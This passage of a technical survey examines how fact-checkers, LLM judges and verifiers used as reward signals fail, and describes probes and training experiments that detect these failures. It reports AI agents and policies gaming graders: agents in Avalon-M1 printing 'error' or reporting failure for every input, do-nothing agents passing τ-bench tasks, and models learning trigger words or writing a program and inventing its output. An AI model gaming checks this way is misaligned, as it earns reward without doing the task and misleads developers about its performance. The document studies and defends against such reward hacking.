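The deletion test of Deng and colleagues measures this dependence directly. They ran four rounds of it on each claim, using only claims whose label was "support" or "refute". Once the evidence is gone, the right response is "not enough info", so a system that depends on its evidence should lose all of its original accuracy. These are the results on FEVER:

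| System | Accuracy before deletion | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The systems rarely switched between "support" and "refute" (at most 3% on any data set), so the share kept is close to the share of correct verdicts that did not change. The system trained with ordinary fine-tuning was the most accurate and depended least on its evidence. Its training examples always included the evidence, so it never had to learn to withhold a verdict.

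REAL, the researchers' remedy, trains on each claim twice. The first copy comes with all the sentences $S$, and the target is the correct label $l^*$ with its evidence $E^*$. The second copy lacks the evidence, and the target is "not enough info" (NEI) with no citation. For a claim $c$, training minimizes

$$-\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) \;-\; \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*).$$

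The claim is identical in both copies, so neither its wording nor the model's memory of the subject can decide between the two targets.

The second copy is misleading if some evidence remains in it. FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence to justify a label, but not always every relevant sentence. The researchers had three language models search for more, and added to the evidence any sentence that at least two models selected. Without this step, verdicts still depended on evidence, but on SciFact the share of claims with both a correct label and at least one correct citation fell from 84.9% to 67.4%.

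REAL was trained only on FEVER, but on three other data sets it kept 4% to 8% of its accuracy after the first deletion, while ordinary fine-tuning kept 90% to 96%. Before deletion, the two were about equally accurate on SciFact and on Check-COVID, a set of claims about the pandemic. On Climate-FEVER, REAL reached 74.9% and ordinary fine-tuning 84.5%. Some of ordinary fine-tuning's lead there may not have come from the evidence, since it kept 96% of its accuracy on that data set after the first deletion.

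Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict may also survive because other sentences still justify it. This could explain part of the stability in the untrained models, but it is a less likely explanation for a system that kept 89% after four deletions. The test also left out claims that lacked evidence from the start, so it does not measure how well REAL handles documents that are only on the same topic.

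### Memory or a guess from the wording

A verdict that stays the same after the evidence is removed may come from memorized knowledge or from a guess based on the claim's wording. Deleting evidence cannot distinguish the two, because the claim alone can prompt either. Deng and colleagues also found that, on most of their data sets, the untrained model's internal state moved closer to its state under a claim-only prompt as they removed evidence. They attribute this to knowledge stored in the model's parameters, but a claim-only prompt also allows guessing from the wording.

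Other tests can tell the two apart:

| Test | Result if the verdict comes from memory | Result if it comes from wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or delete the evidence | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
| Replace names with placeholders | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays |
| Use claims about events after training | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays |
| Train a classifier with no prior knowledge | It does no better than a constant verdict | It beats a constant verdict |

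Schuster and colleagues ran a version of the last test on FEVER. A claim-only classifier reached 57.3% accuracy when its word representations had been learned from a large body of text, and 54.1% when they started out random. Prior knowledge therefore added about 3 points, and most of the remaining lead over the 33.3% baseline came from the wording of the claims.

Memory seems to matter more for a modern language model without fact-checking training. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then replaced the names with placeholders and asked again.

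| | Original claims | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| True claims accepted (TPR) | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims accepted (FPR) | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| J | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Accuracy barely changed, because 67.9% of the claims were false and the model rejected more of them. But J fell by about three quarters. For example, the model labeled the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine as true with certainty, then labeled it as false with equal certainty once placeholders hid the country and the disease.

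Replacing names also makes a claim vaguer, which could make any model more likely to reject it. As a control, Lu and Setiawan ran the test on an older model trained before the outcomes occurred. Its results moved in the opposite direction, which supports memory as the explanation.

### When background knowledge becomes a fault

One can reply that using sound knowledge is fine if the verdict is right. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats checking claims from memory as a task in its own right. Confirming that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris doesn't require a search, and retrieval adds cost and errors of its own. Claude Opus's results support this reply, since its memory was much more reliable than the pages the retrieval system found.

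The reply fails when the facts have changed. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. Lu and Setiawan describe how Facebook removed posts in 2020 that said COVID-19 came from a laboratory, then allowed them in May 2021 as the hypothesis gained serious attention. A model tested on old claims like these may have been trained on text that reports what happened later, which would make its score overstate how well it can judge new claims.

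Retrieval can have the same effect. When Lu and Setiawan allowed evidence published after the AVeriTeC claims, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute about half of the increase to hindsight and the rest to having more evidence.

Local facts, such as the opening hours of one library, may not appear in any training data. Results on the claims with placeholders, which Qwen3-14B could not check from memory, suggest that it would reject most true claims about such facts. It rejected 87% of the true claims in that test. If a fact-checker with this default supplied the reward, a policy would learn to avoid true statements missing from the fact-checker's training data.

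When a source states a surprising fact, the model's memory contradicts the evidence, as it does for judges that override a reference answer. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) had GPT-4o-mini score summaries against Wikipedia articles and against versions rewritten to state something false. With the real articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the rewritten articles, where the unsupported summary matched the real world, this rose to 3.1%. The effect is small, but the article provided should have been enough to identify the supported summary.

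A fact-checker can reach a correct verdict from memory and still cite a sentence that does not support it. Readers then cannot verify the verdict from the citation, and a developer who rewards the verdict also rewards the bad citation.

### Scores that reward obvious claims

A fact-checker can judge every claim correctly and still give the wrong response a high score. To score a long text, developers often split it into short claims, check each one, and report the share that are supported, called factual precision. FActScore, a widely used metric, works this way. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by repeating that Biden is a human.

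The metric also discourages informative claims. Suppose a policy can write one obvious sentence about a person and a second, informative one that has a 30% chance of being true. The obvious sentence alone scores 100%. Writing both scores 100% if the second is true and 50% if it is false, an average of 65%, so the policy scores higher on average by leaving the second sentence out.

Core, the method of Jiang and colleagues, selects which claims to check. It first lists statements that are true of almost any subject of the kind, such as "this person exists". A trained model then estimates the probability $P(c \mid H)$ that a claim $c$ is true given those statements $H$, and the claim's weight is its surprise:

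$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

Core then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight, under two conditions. No chosen claim may imply another, which removes repetition, and a minimum share of the chosen claims must follow from the sentences they came from. Only the chosen claims go to the fact-checker.

Suppose a biography claims that its subject is a person, which has a probability of 0.99, and that she won a national chess title in 1987, which has a probability of 0.01. Core weights these claims at 0.01 and 4.6. If the chess claim is false, ordinary factual precision is 50%, and repeating the obvious claim nine more times raises it to 91%. Core discards the repetitions. It also subtracts a small constant from each weight, which makes the obvious claim's weight negative, so Core drops that claim too. Only the chess claim remains, so the score is 0% if it is false and 100% if it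 is true.

The weights also discourage asserting every possible outcome. If a text states that a coin landed both heads and tails, a fact-checker could split this into two claims and find one of them true. Each claim has a probability of 0.5, so their weights add up to 1.4. The combined claim is nearly impossible and has a much larger weight, so Core checks it instead and finds it false.

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained two small models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. These are the FActScore results:

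| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, even though it is a much weaker model. With Core, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored higher. But these models had learned to exploit the ordinary score, and a policy trained against Core might exploit other weaknesses, for instance by making one safe claim that is just informative enough to pass the filter.

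### Stock phrases and important claims

Some factuality metrics give high scores to text that makes no claim about the subject. Ramprasad and Wallace built the fragment "the document discusses" from two-word phrases typical of high-scoring summaries. On its own, the fragment scored more than 0.2 points higher than real summaries on four metrics based on specially trained models. Adding it to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, chosen because the increase was large, the score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to grade the same summaries, its scores barely changed.

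Removing filler and obvious claims still leaves the remaining claims weighted equally. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, show how equal weighting hides the most important error. They collected answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o falsify or remove the key fact in each. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, one altered answer said Sioux instead of Apache and left the other details intact.

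Their VITAL metrics have a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, without regard to whether it is true. One metric reports the share of vital claims with support, and another flags a response if any vital claim lacks it. On questions with a single answer, the results were:

| Metric | Original answers | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
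| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims with support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Responses flagged for a vital error | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

FActScore fell by only 6 points when the main answer was wrong, while the share of vital claims that were supported fell by 24. Both changed by less than a point when the key fact was missing, because they measure precision, which covers only the claims a response contains. A companion metric for omissions, the share of vital facts included in the response, dropped from 52.4% to 27.5%.

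Flagging caught most of the false answers but also 45% of the originals. If all the originals were correct, a verifier that rejected flagged responses would have a J of 0.45. Some originals probably contained real errors, so the true J may be higher. The metrics were also less sensitive on open-ended requests such as biographies, because it is less clear which facts are vital. On these requests, the share of supported vital claims fell from 82.7% to 75.4%.

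The most surprising claims in a response may not be the most important. Core might give a low weight to the claim that Geronimo was Apache because it is well known, even though it is the whole answer to the question. It could give a high weight to an obscure date in the same response that hardly matters. Wanner and colleagues leave open how much more a vital claim should count than a minor one and suggest that the answer may depend on the user and the kind of question.

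## How to run and read a constant-answer probe

In a constant-answer probe, the tester submits the same answer to every question and counts how often the verifier accepts it. A perfect verifier would accept that answer exactly as often as it is correct. The probe requires no training run and no access to the verifier's internals.

### Steps of the probe

1. Group the questions by answer type, such as yes/no, option letter, small whole number, year or person's name.
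2. In each group, find the modal answer in the key and the modal answer among the policy's samples. Take the same number of samples for every question, and merge equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 before counting.
3. Submit each of these answers to every question in the group, with the same prompt, answer format and acceptance threshold as in training.
4. Record each verdict beside the key's answer to that question.
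5. Calculate the acceptance rate separately for questions where the constant answer is right and questions where it is wrong.

The grouping matters because "no" is a meaningless reply to a question that asks for a name, and a verifier that accepts such a reply has a different fault from one that accepts a likely answer.

The modal answer from the key shows how much reward a policy could get by guessing. The modal answer from the policy's samples shows which error is likely to affect training first, because an error's exposure depends on how often the policy gives that answer. The two can differ, for example if the most common answer in the key is 2 but the policy most often writes 0.

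Submitting only a bare answer can underestimate how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. Xu and colleagues found that reward-model scores changed most when only the final answer remained, so a verifier that reads the reasoning may reject a lone "no" but accept it at the end of a fluent argument. To check this, the tester can also submit the policy's own responses that end in the most common answer and count how many the verifier accepts on questions where that answer is wrong.

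A reward model gives a score instead of a verdict. If training applies a threshold to that score, the tester can use the same threshold. Otherwise, the tester can measure how often the constant answer outscores the correct answer to the same question.

### Controls

A verifier may accept a wrong modal answer because it accepts many wrong answers. Four controls help to separate the possible causes:

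| Control | How to build it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong answer | Draw evenly from the wrong answers of the same type | General leniency |
| Shuffled answers | Give each question the key's answer to another question | Leniency toward answers at their usual frequency |
| Empty response | Submit nothing, or only the answer format | Acceptance of meaningless output |
| Unusual correct answer | Submit the right answer where that answer is rare in the key | Rejection of unfamiliar truths |

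The random answers should include rare answers as often as common ones. If the tester draws them in proportion to how often they appear in the answer key, the most common answer also dominates the control, and the comparison hides the effect.

The probe must include unusual correct answers because a verifier biased toward likely answers can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. Suppose a verifier accepts the modal answer on 98% of the questions where it is right, but accepts rare correct answers only 70% of the time. The policy then earns less reward for the rare answers, even if the verifier never accepts a wrong one. The tester should write these answers in the answer key's usual format so that the verifier doesn't reject them because of their notation.

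### A worked example

Suppose a group contains 1,000 questions, the modal answer is right on 300 of them, and the verifier accepts it on 580. Where the answer is right, the verifier accepts it 98% of the time, which accounts for 294 acceptances. The other 286 fall on the 700 questions where it is wrong:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{0.58 - 0.30 \times 0.98}{0.70} = \frac{0.286}{0.70} \approx 41\%$$

If random wrong answers pass 6% of the time on the same questions, general leniency explains 6 of the 41 percentage points, and the other 35 are specific to this answer. J for the modal answer is 0.98 − 0.41 = 0.57.

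The shuffled answers show whether the verifier also favors other common answers. Shuffling puts the modal answer on about 30% of the questions. If the other answers are all rare, about 23% of the wrong pairings contain the modal answer, and the verifier should accept about 14% of all wrong pairings (0.23 × 41% + 0.77 × 6%). A much higher rate would suggest that the verifier also favors the second and third most common answers.

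The precision of the FPR depends on $n$, the number of questions where the answer is wrong. For a measured rate $f$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}.$$

With 500 questions where the modal answer is wrong and a rate of 41%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 45%. A difference of 35 points from the random answers is therefore far too large to be due to chance. But if the modal answer is right 90% of the time, a set of 500 questions contains only 50 where it is wrong, and the standard error rises to 7 points. The tester would need 5,000 questions to reach the same precision. Questions written from one template also tend to produce the same verdict, so they give less precision than the same number of independent questions.

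Errors in the answer key inflate the FPR, because accepting a right answer that the key marks wrong counts as a false positive. The tester can correct for this by checking a sample of the apparent false positives. Suppose the verifier accepts 204 of 500 answers that the key marks wrong, and the sample suggests that a fifth of the 204 are right. Removing those from both counts leaves about 163 false positives among 459 wrong answers, which lowers the FPR from 41% to about 36%.

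### Whether to change the data or the verifier

If the verifier accepts the constant answer about as often as that answer is correct, and rarely accepts it where it is wrong, the verifier is working. A policy can still earn reward by guessing because the answer key is skewed toward that answer, and the developer needs to change the data. If the verifier accepts the answer far more often than it is correct, the verifier is approving wrong answers, and balancing the questions will not fix that.

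The totals alone can mislead, as these four hypothetical verifiers show:

| True share | Total acceptance | Acceptance where right | Acceptance where wrong | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 99% | 2% | Skewed key |
| 30% | 58% | 98% | 41% | Faulty verifier |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 21% | Faulty verifier, with errors that cancel out |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Faulty verifier and skewed key |

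In the third row, total acceptance equals the true share because the verifier wrongly rejects about as many answers as it wrongly accepts. In the last row, acceptance exceeds the true share by only 10 points, although the verifier accepts every wrong "no". The calibrated verifier from the opening example would score this way. When an answer is usually right, acceptance can't rise far above the true share, so the FPR is the better guide.

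The random answers show whether a faulty verifier favors the modal answer or is too lenient toward all answers. If they also pass 41% of the time, the problem is general leniency.

A skewed answer key and a faulty verifier can both raise the reward for a constant answer. In the worked example, a policy that always gives the modal answer earns an average reward of 0.58, about half of it for wrong answers. A perfect verifier would lower this to 0.30, which is still more than a policy could earn by solving a fifth of the questions. The developer should therefore compare the constant answer's reward with the policy's current reward before deciding that the remaining skew is harmless.

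### Content-free inputs and dummy answers

Researchers used similar probes on language models before using them on verifiers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt with labeled film reviews, followed by "N/A" in place of a new review. An unbiased model would have given "Positive" and "Negative" equal probability, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

The correction divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label on the content-free input. The corrected prediction is "Positive" only if the model originally gave that label more than 61.8%, so a review that scored 60% "Positive" becomes "Negative". Across a range of tasks, the method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

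Part of the bias was a preference for common words. On a set with equal numbers of examples from 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted that topic.

An apparently empty input can still carry information. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both were replaced with "N/A", the model leaned toward answering yes, probably because the two strings matched. Similarly, a verifier whose reference answer is "not available" could approve a tester's "N/A" because the two match in meaning. It is safer to try several empty forms and set aside questions for which an empty reply could be right.

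*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges with constant answers. The judges graded answers to trivia questions against reference answers. In three of the tests, the answer was always wrong: "Yes", "Sure", or a repetition of the question. In a fourth, it was a reference answer copied word for word.

The judges mostly rejected answers that repeated the question but were less reliable on "Yes" and "Sure". Llama-2 70B accepted many of these dummy answers even though it agreed fairly well with human graders on ordinary ones. Some judges also rejected exact copies of a reference answer, so a probe needs correct answers as well as wrong ones.

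"Yes" is an unlikely answer to a trivia question, so these tests did not measure whether judges prefer likely answers. Thakur and colleagues suspected that irrelevant replies confused the judges, and that most judges could recognize a plausible wrong answer, such as the wrong author's name, by comparing it with the reference. Submitting the most common name in the answer key would have tested this directly.

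Thakur and colleagues also estimated each judge's leniency from its ordinary verdicts. In their model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise says "correct" with probability $P_+$, whatever the answer. This implies

$$\text{FPR} = (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad \text{TPR} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+,$$

so $J = P_c$. Their estimates give the following rates:

| Judge | $P_c$, equal to J | $P_+$ | Implied FPR | Implied TPR |
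|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 96% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 99% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 100% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 74% |

Llama-2 70B and JudgeLM 7B have almost the same J but make opposite errors. A constant-answer probe tests the statistical model's assumption that a judge is equally lenient toward every wrong answer. The assumption fails if the modal answer, when wrong, passes much more often than other wrong answers.

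These weaknesses affect published rankings as well, and constant responses have topped leaderboards scored by LLM judges.

### Agents that do nothing

For an agent that books flights or edits files, the equivalent of an empty response is to take no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database is in the right state at the end of the conversation. In some tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged.

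An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that replied with all the data it could access did slightly better than the one that did nothing, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because some tasks require only that certain text appear in the reply.

Whether the data or the verifier is at fault depends on what counts as correct, as it does with a lopsided answer key. The do-nothing agent leaves the database in the correct final state on every task it passes, but the designers wanted an agent to look up the ticket, apply the rules and refuse the request.

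The verifier fault was clearer in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where the LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish the scores of trivial agents, but only one of the ten benchmarks they assessed did so.

*Anchor* (2026) reports that on 300 tasks in the business software Odoo, taking no action always earned zero reward and replaying a known solution always earned full reward. These results rule out tasks that start solved and tasks that nobody can solve, but they do not show how the verifier treats a plausible wrong attempt.

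*ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing agents, addresses this by altering correct action sequences in ways known to preserve or destroy their correctness. It notes that such sequences may not resemble what a real agent would do, so it also uses 450 sequences labeled by hand. A prompted LLM judge had a precision of 0.53, a recall of 0.83 and 72% agreement with the labels. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about a third of the failed attempts. By the same calculation, the platform's own verifier, which agreed with 98% of the labels, accepted fewer than 1%.

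### Constant answers that a policy finds first

During training, the policy may learn a high-scoring constant answer before a tester finds it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of language-model agents in 147 environments, describes checking 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for such answers every one to three days. A large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score usually meant the agents had found a constant answer.

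In one environment, the agents wrote an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Printing "error" for every input scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In another, the agents wrote a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible shader compilation tests expected failure. Always reporting failure accounted for about 80% of each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37.

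The developers now include constant answers in the tests of each affected environment. Programs that always pass, always fail, return nothing or repeat one answer must score about zero.

### Guesses that the probe misses

A constant-answer probe can miss a verifier that rewards random guessing. One environment in *Avalon-M1* asked programs to separate valid from invalid cryptographic data, and multiplied the accuracy on valid cases by the accuracy on invalid ones. A constant verdict scores 1 × 0 = 0, so the probe finds nothing wrong, but a coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the available credit. The developers calculated that random verdicts would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation. J would have given zero to both the constant verdict and the coin flip.

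Copying part of the question can also work. In a chemistry environment, the agents had to name the ingredients that react to form a given product, and the grader measured how similar their answer was to the true ingredients. Because a product resembles its ingredients, submitting the product scored 0.67, while wrong answers from genuine attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

An answer can stay in the same position while its wording changes. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether voice agents respond to how a caller sounds. If the options had stayed in their original order, a policy that chose the second tool whenever the caller sounded wrong would have scored 0.977. The researchers removed this advantage by shuffling the options for each question. A tester should therefore try always choosing the same position, as well as always giving the same words.

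The most important gap in the probe is that it can miss answers that are typical only within a narrow topic. Imagine 1,000 questions that ask for a person's name, of which 40 are about football. The verifier wrongly accepts one famous footballer on half of the football questions and on 1% of the others. Its overall FPR for that name is about 3%, lower than the 6% for random wrong answers in the worked example. Grouping by topic would reveal the problem, but with only 40 football questions, the standard error of that group's FPR is 8 points.

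It is more efficient to generate a likely wrong answer for each question than to use a constant answer. The tester can have a model guess from the topic and answer type alone, discard the correct guesses, and compare how often the verifier approves the rest with how often it approves obscure wrong answers from the same topic. This takes more compute, and the result depends on whether the guessing model assigns high probability to the same answers as the verifier.

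The probe also does not apply to majority-vote reward, under which a fixed string has no stable acceptance rate.

### Warning signs during training

A probe run before training cannot show whether the policy will learn to give the constant answer. Three measurements during training can help: the entropy of answers across prompts, the share of the most common answer, and gold reward.

If $f_a$ is the share of prompts to which the policy gives answer $a$, the answer entropy is

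$$H = -\sum_a f_a \log_2 f_a.$$

The developer should calculate the entropy of the policy's answers across different questions of the same type. On four-option questions with a balanced key, a policy that is always right has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy falls to about 1.36 bits if a policy gives one option 70% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Answer entropy differs from the entropy of the policy's responses to a single prompt, which also falls when the policy becomes sure of the right answer. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of health. Answer entropy is informative only when compared with the key, since it should be low if 90% of the correct answers are "no".

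The share of the top answer is easier to interpret, because the developer can compare it with that answer's share of the answer key. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses a version of this measure for simulated problems with two possible answers. Its value is 0 when the policy prefers each answer on half the problems and 1 when it prefers the same answer on all of them. Ding counts a run as collapsed if the value ends above 0.5, meaning the policy prefers one answer on more than 75% of the problems.

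In the collapsed simulations, which used majority-vote reward, the training reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Near the boundary between stable and collapsing runs, the first 100 or so passes through the data determined the outcome, so checking only at the end would be too late. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions. In one collapsed run, the model's most likely answer to every question was the same letter, and its accuracy was 12%.

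Training can fail even when the answers stay varied. Ding also trained a small network with a bonus for keeping its answers balanced. The answers stayed balanced, so answer entropy and the top answer's share would both have looked normal, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had settled on a pattern unrelated to the task.

A trusted (gold) reward would have revealed the problem. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting one beside the training reward, and measuring the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A sample of 400 responses is enough to detect a large gap between the two rewards, since the standard error of the gold accuracy is then at most 2.5 percentage points.

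The sample has to use the same kind of questions as the training data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models from before and after the collapse of majority-vote training on mathematics and found similar scores on programming and general-knowledge tests. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the box used for final answers, a format the other tests did not use.

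When most answers in the key are "no", average gold reward can rise even as the policy moves toward answering "no" every time. The developer can detect this by recording gold reward separately for questions where the policy's top answer is wrong. If gold reward falls on those questions while the overall average rises, the policy is learning the base rate.

The model's most common answer can change during training, so the answer the tester probed beforehand may no longer be relevant. When a new answer's share of the model's outputs rises above its share of the answer key, the tester can submit that answer to every question and measure the verifier's FPR on it before training continues.

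## Training experiments with flawed verifiers

A constant-answer probe shows which wrong answers a verifier accepts, but only a training run shows which of them a policy learns to give. In the most controlled experiments, researchers start with an exact checker and add a known error. They train the policy on the flawed verdicts while using the exact checker to record gold reward.

### Random errors and learnable errors

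*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a checker for decimal sums with three to six terms. It trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, starting from an accuracy of about 20%. Some errors flipped the checker's verdict at random. Others were systematic, such as accepting any answer within 10% of the right one or any response containing a certain trigger word. The table shows how often each trained model solved a new problem on a single attempt (pass@1).

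| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with trigger word A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with trigger word B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

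Random verifier errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by at most 13.5. When the verifier rejected one format, scores barely fell because the models stopped using that format. Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from.

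The checker accepted both trigger words every time, but only word B destroyed the models' ability, because the two words came with different kinds of response. The models put word A at the start of an ordinary solution and still did the arithmetic. With word B, they learned to write a short program instead and then make up its output.

J was never negative in the trigger-word runs, because the checker accepted every correct answer. The equation of Rad and colleagues would therefore not predict a collapse, but it treats each question separately and all of a question's wrong answers alike. The collapse probably happened because the trigger earned a reward on every question, while each correct sum earned one on a single question. This would make the trigger much easier to learn in a network that shares its parameters across questions.

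To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase $t$, they calculated the average advantage $A^*$, under the exact checker, of the starting model's responses $y$ that contained it:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\bigr]$$

This conditional advantage is positive if responses with the phrase tend to be better than the model's other responses to the same question. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

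| Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Gold reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse, while rare ones disappeared as the policy learned to solve the problems.

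Egashira and colleagues did not test high-prior answers, which are common before training, but their result suggests what would happen if a verifier approved them. Over a whole data set in which the high-prior answer is usually right, its conditional advantage should be positive, which points to a plateau. On the questions where it is wrong, its conditional advantage is negative, which points to a collapse that is limited to those questions and would not show up in average accuracy.

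The false positive rate at the start of training did not reliably predict the outcome. When the researchers accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer, the initial false positive rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. Word B did not harm an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because that model never produced it. When the checker accepted word B only 80% of the time, training slowed but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the word.

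Using the exact checker on every tenth step made most of the plateaus temporary. With word B, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact checker on every second step.

### Wrong reference answers that the policy already favors

When researchers put the policy's own mistakes in the answer key, the checker rewards a wrong answer that the policy already tends to give and rejects the right one. This setup resembles a verifier that approves likely errors more closely than rewarding a trigger word does, because a trigger word isn't an answer.

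In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used this method to check earlier reports that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from correct ones. They examined a published set of mathematics problems whose reference answers were supposed to be mistakes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a sample of 20, eight of these answers were correct. They removed 16.4% of the set and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

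After training with only wrong reference answers, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than after training with correct ones. With a mix of correct and wrong answers, the gap grew steadily with the share of wrong ones, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The model trained on wrong answers still beat its starting point on a single attempt, but with several attempts per problem (pass@k for k above 1), it scored up to 6.1 points below that starting point. It also did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Much of the single-attempt gain may therefore have come from learning the format, while the range of problems the model could solve shrank.

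The training reward averaged 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with correct ones, because the policy already favored those wrong answers. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would therefore have preferred the worse run.

Random wrong answers did more harm in this experiment than wrong answers that the policy favors. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. The likely reason is that the policy matched a random number only by accident, and GRPO gives a lone match a large advantage, so training strongly reinforced whatever had produced it.

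To isolate the policy's role, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared wrong reference answers that the policy produced with ones it would almost never produce (*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and three tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 on the other tests.

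| Share of wrong references | Mathematics, policy never gives them | Mathematics, policy gives them | Other tests, policy never gives them | Other tests, policy gives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Training reinforces a wrong reference answer if the policy gives that answer, whereas the problem is merely wasted if the policy never gives it. When 90% of the reference answers were wrong answers that the policy did give, the model ended up below its starting point on both the mathematics tests and the other tests. At 50%, the two kinds of error looked almost equally harmful on mathematics but differed by 8 points on the other tests.
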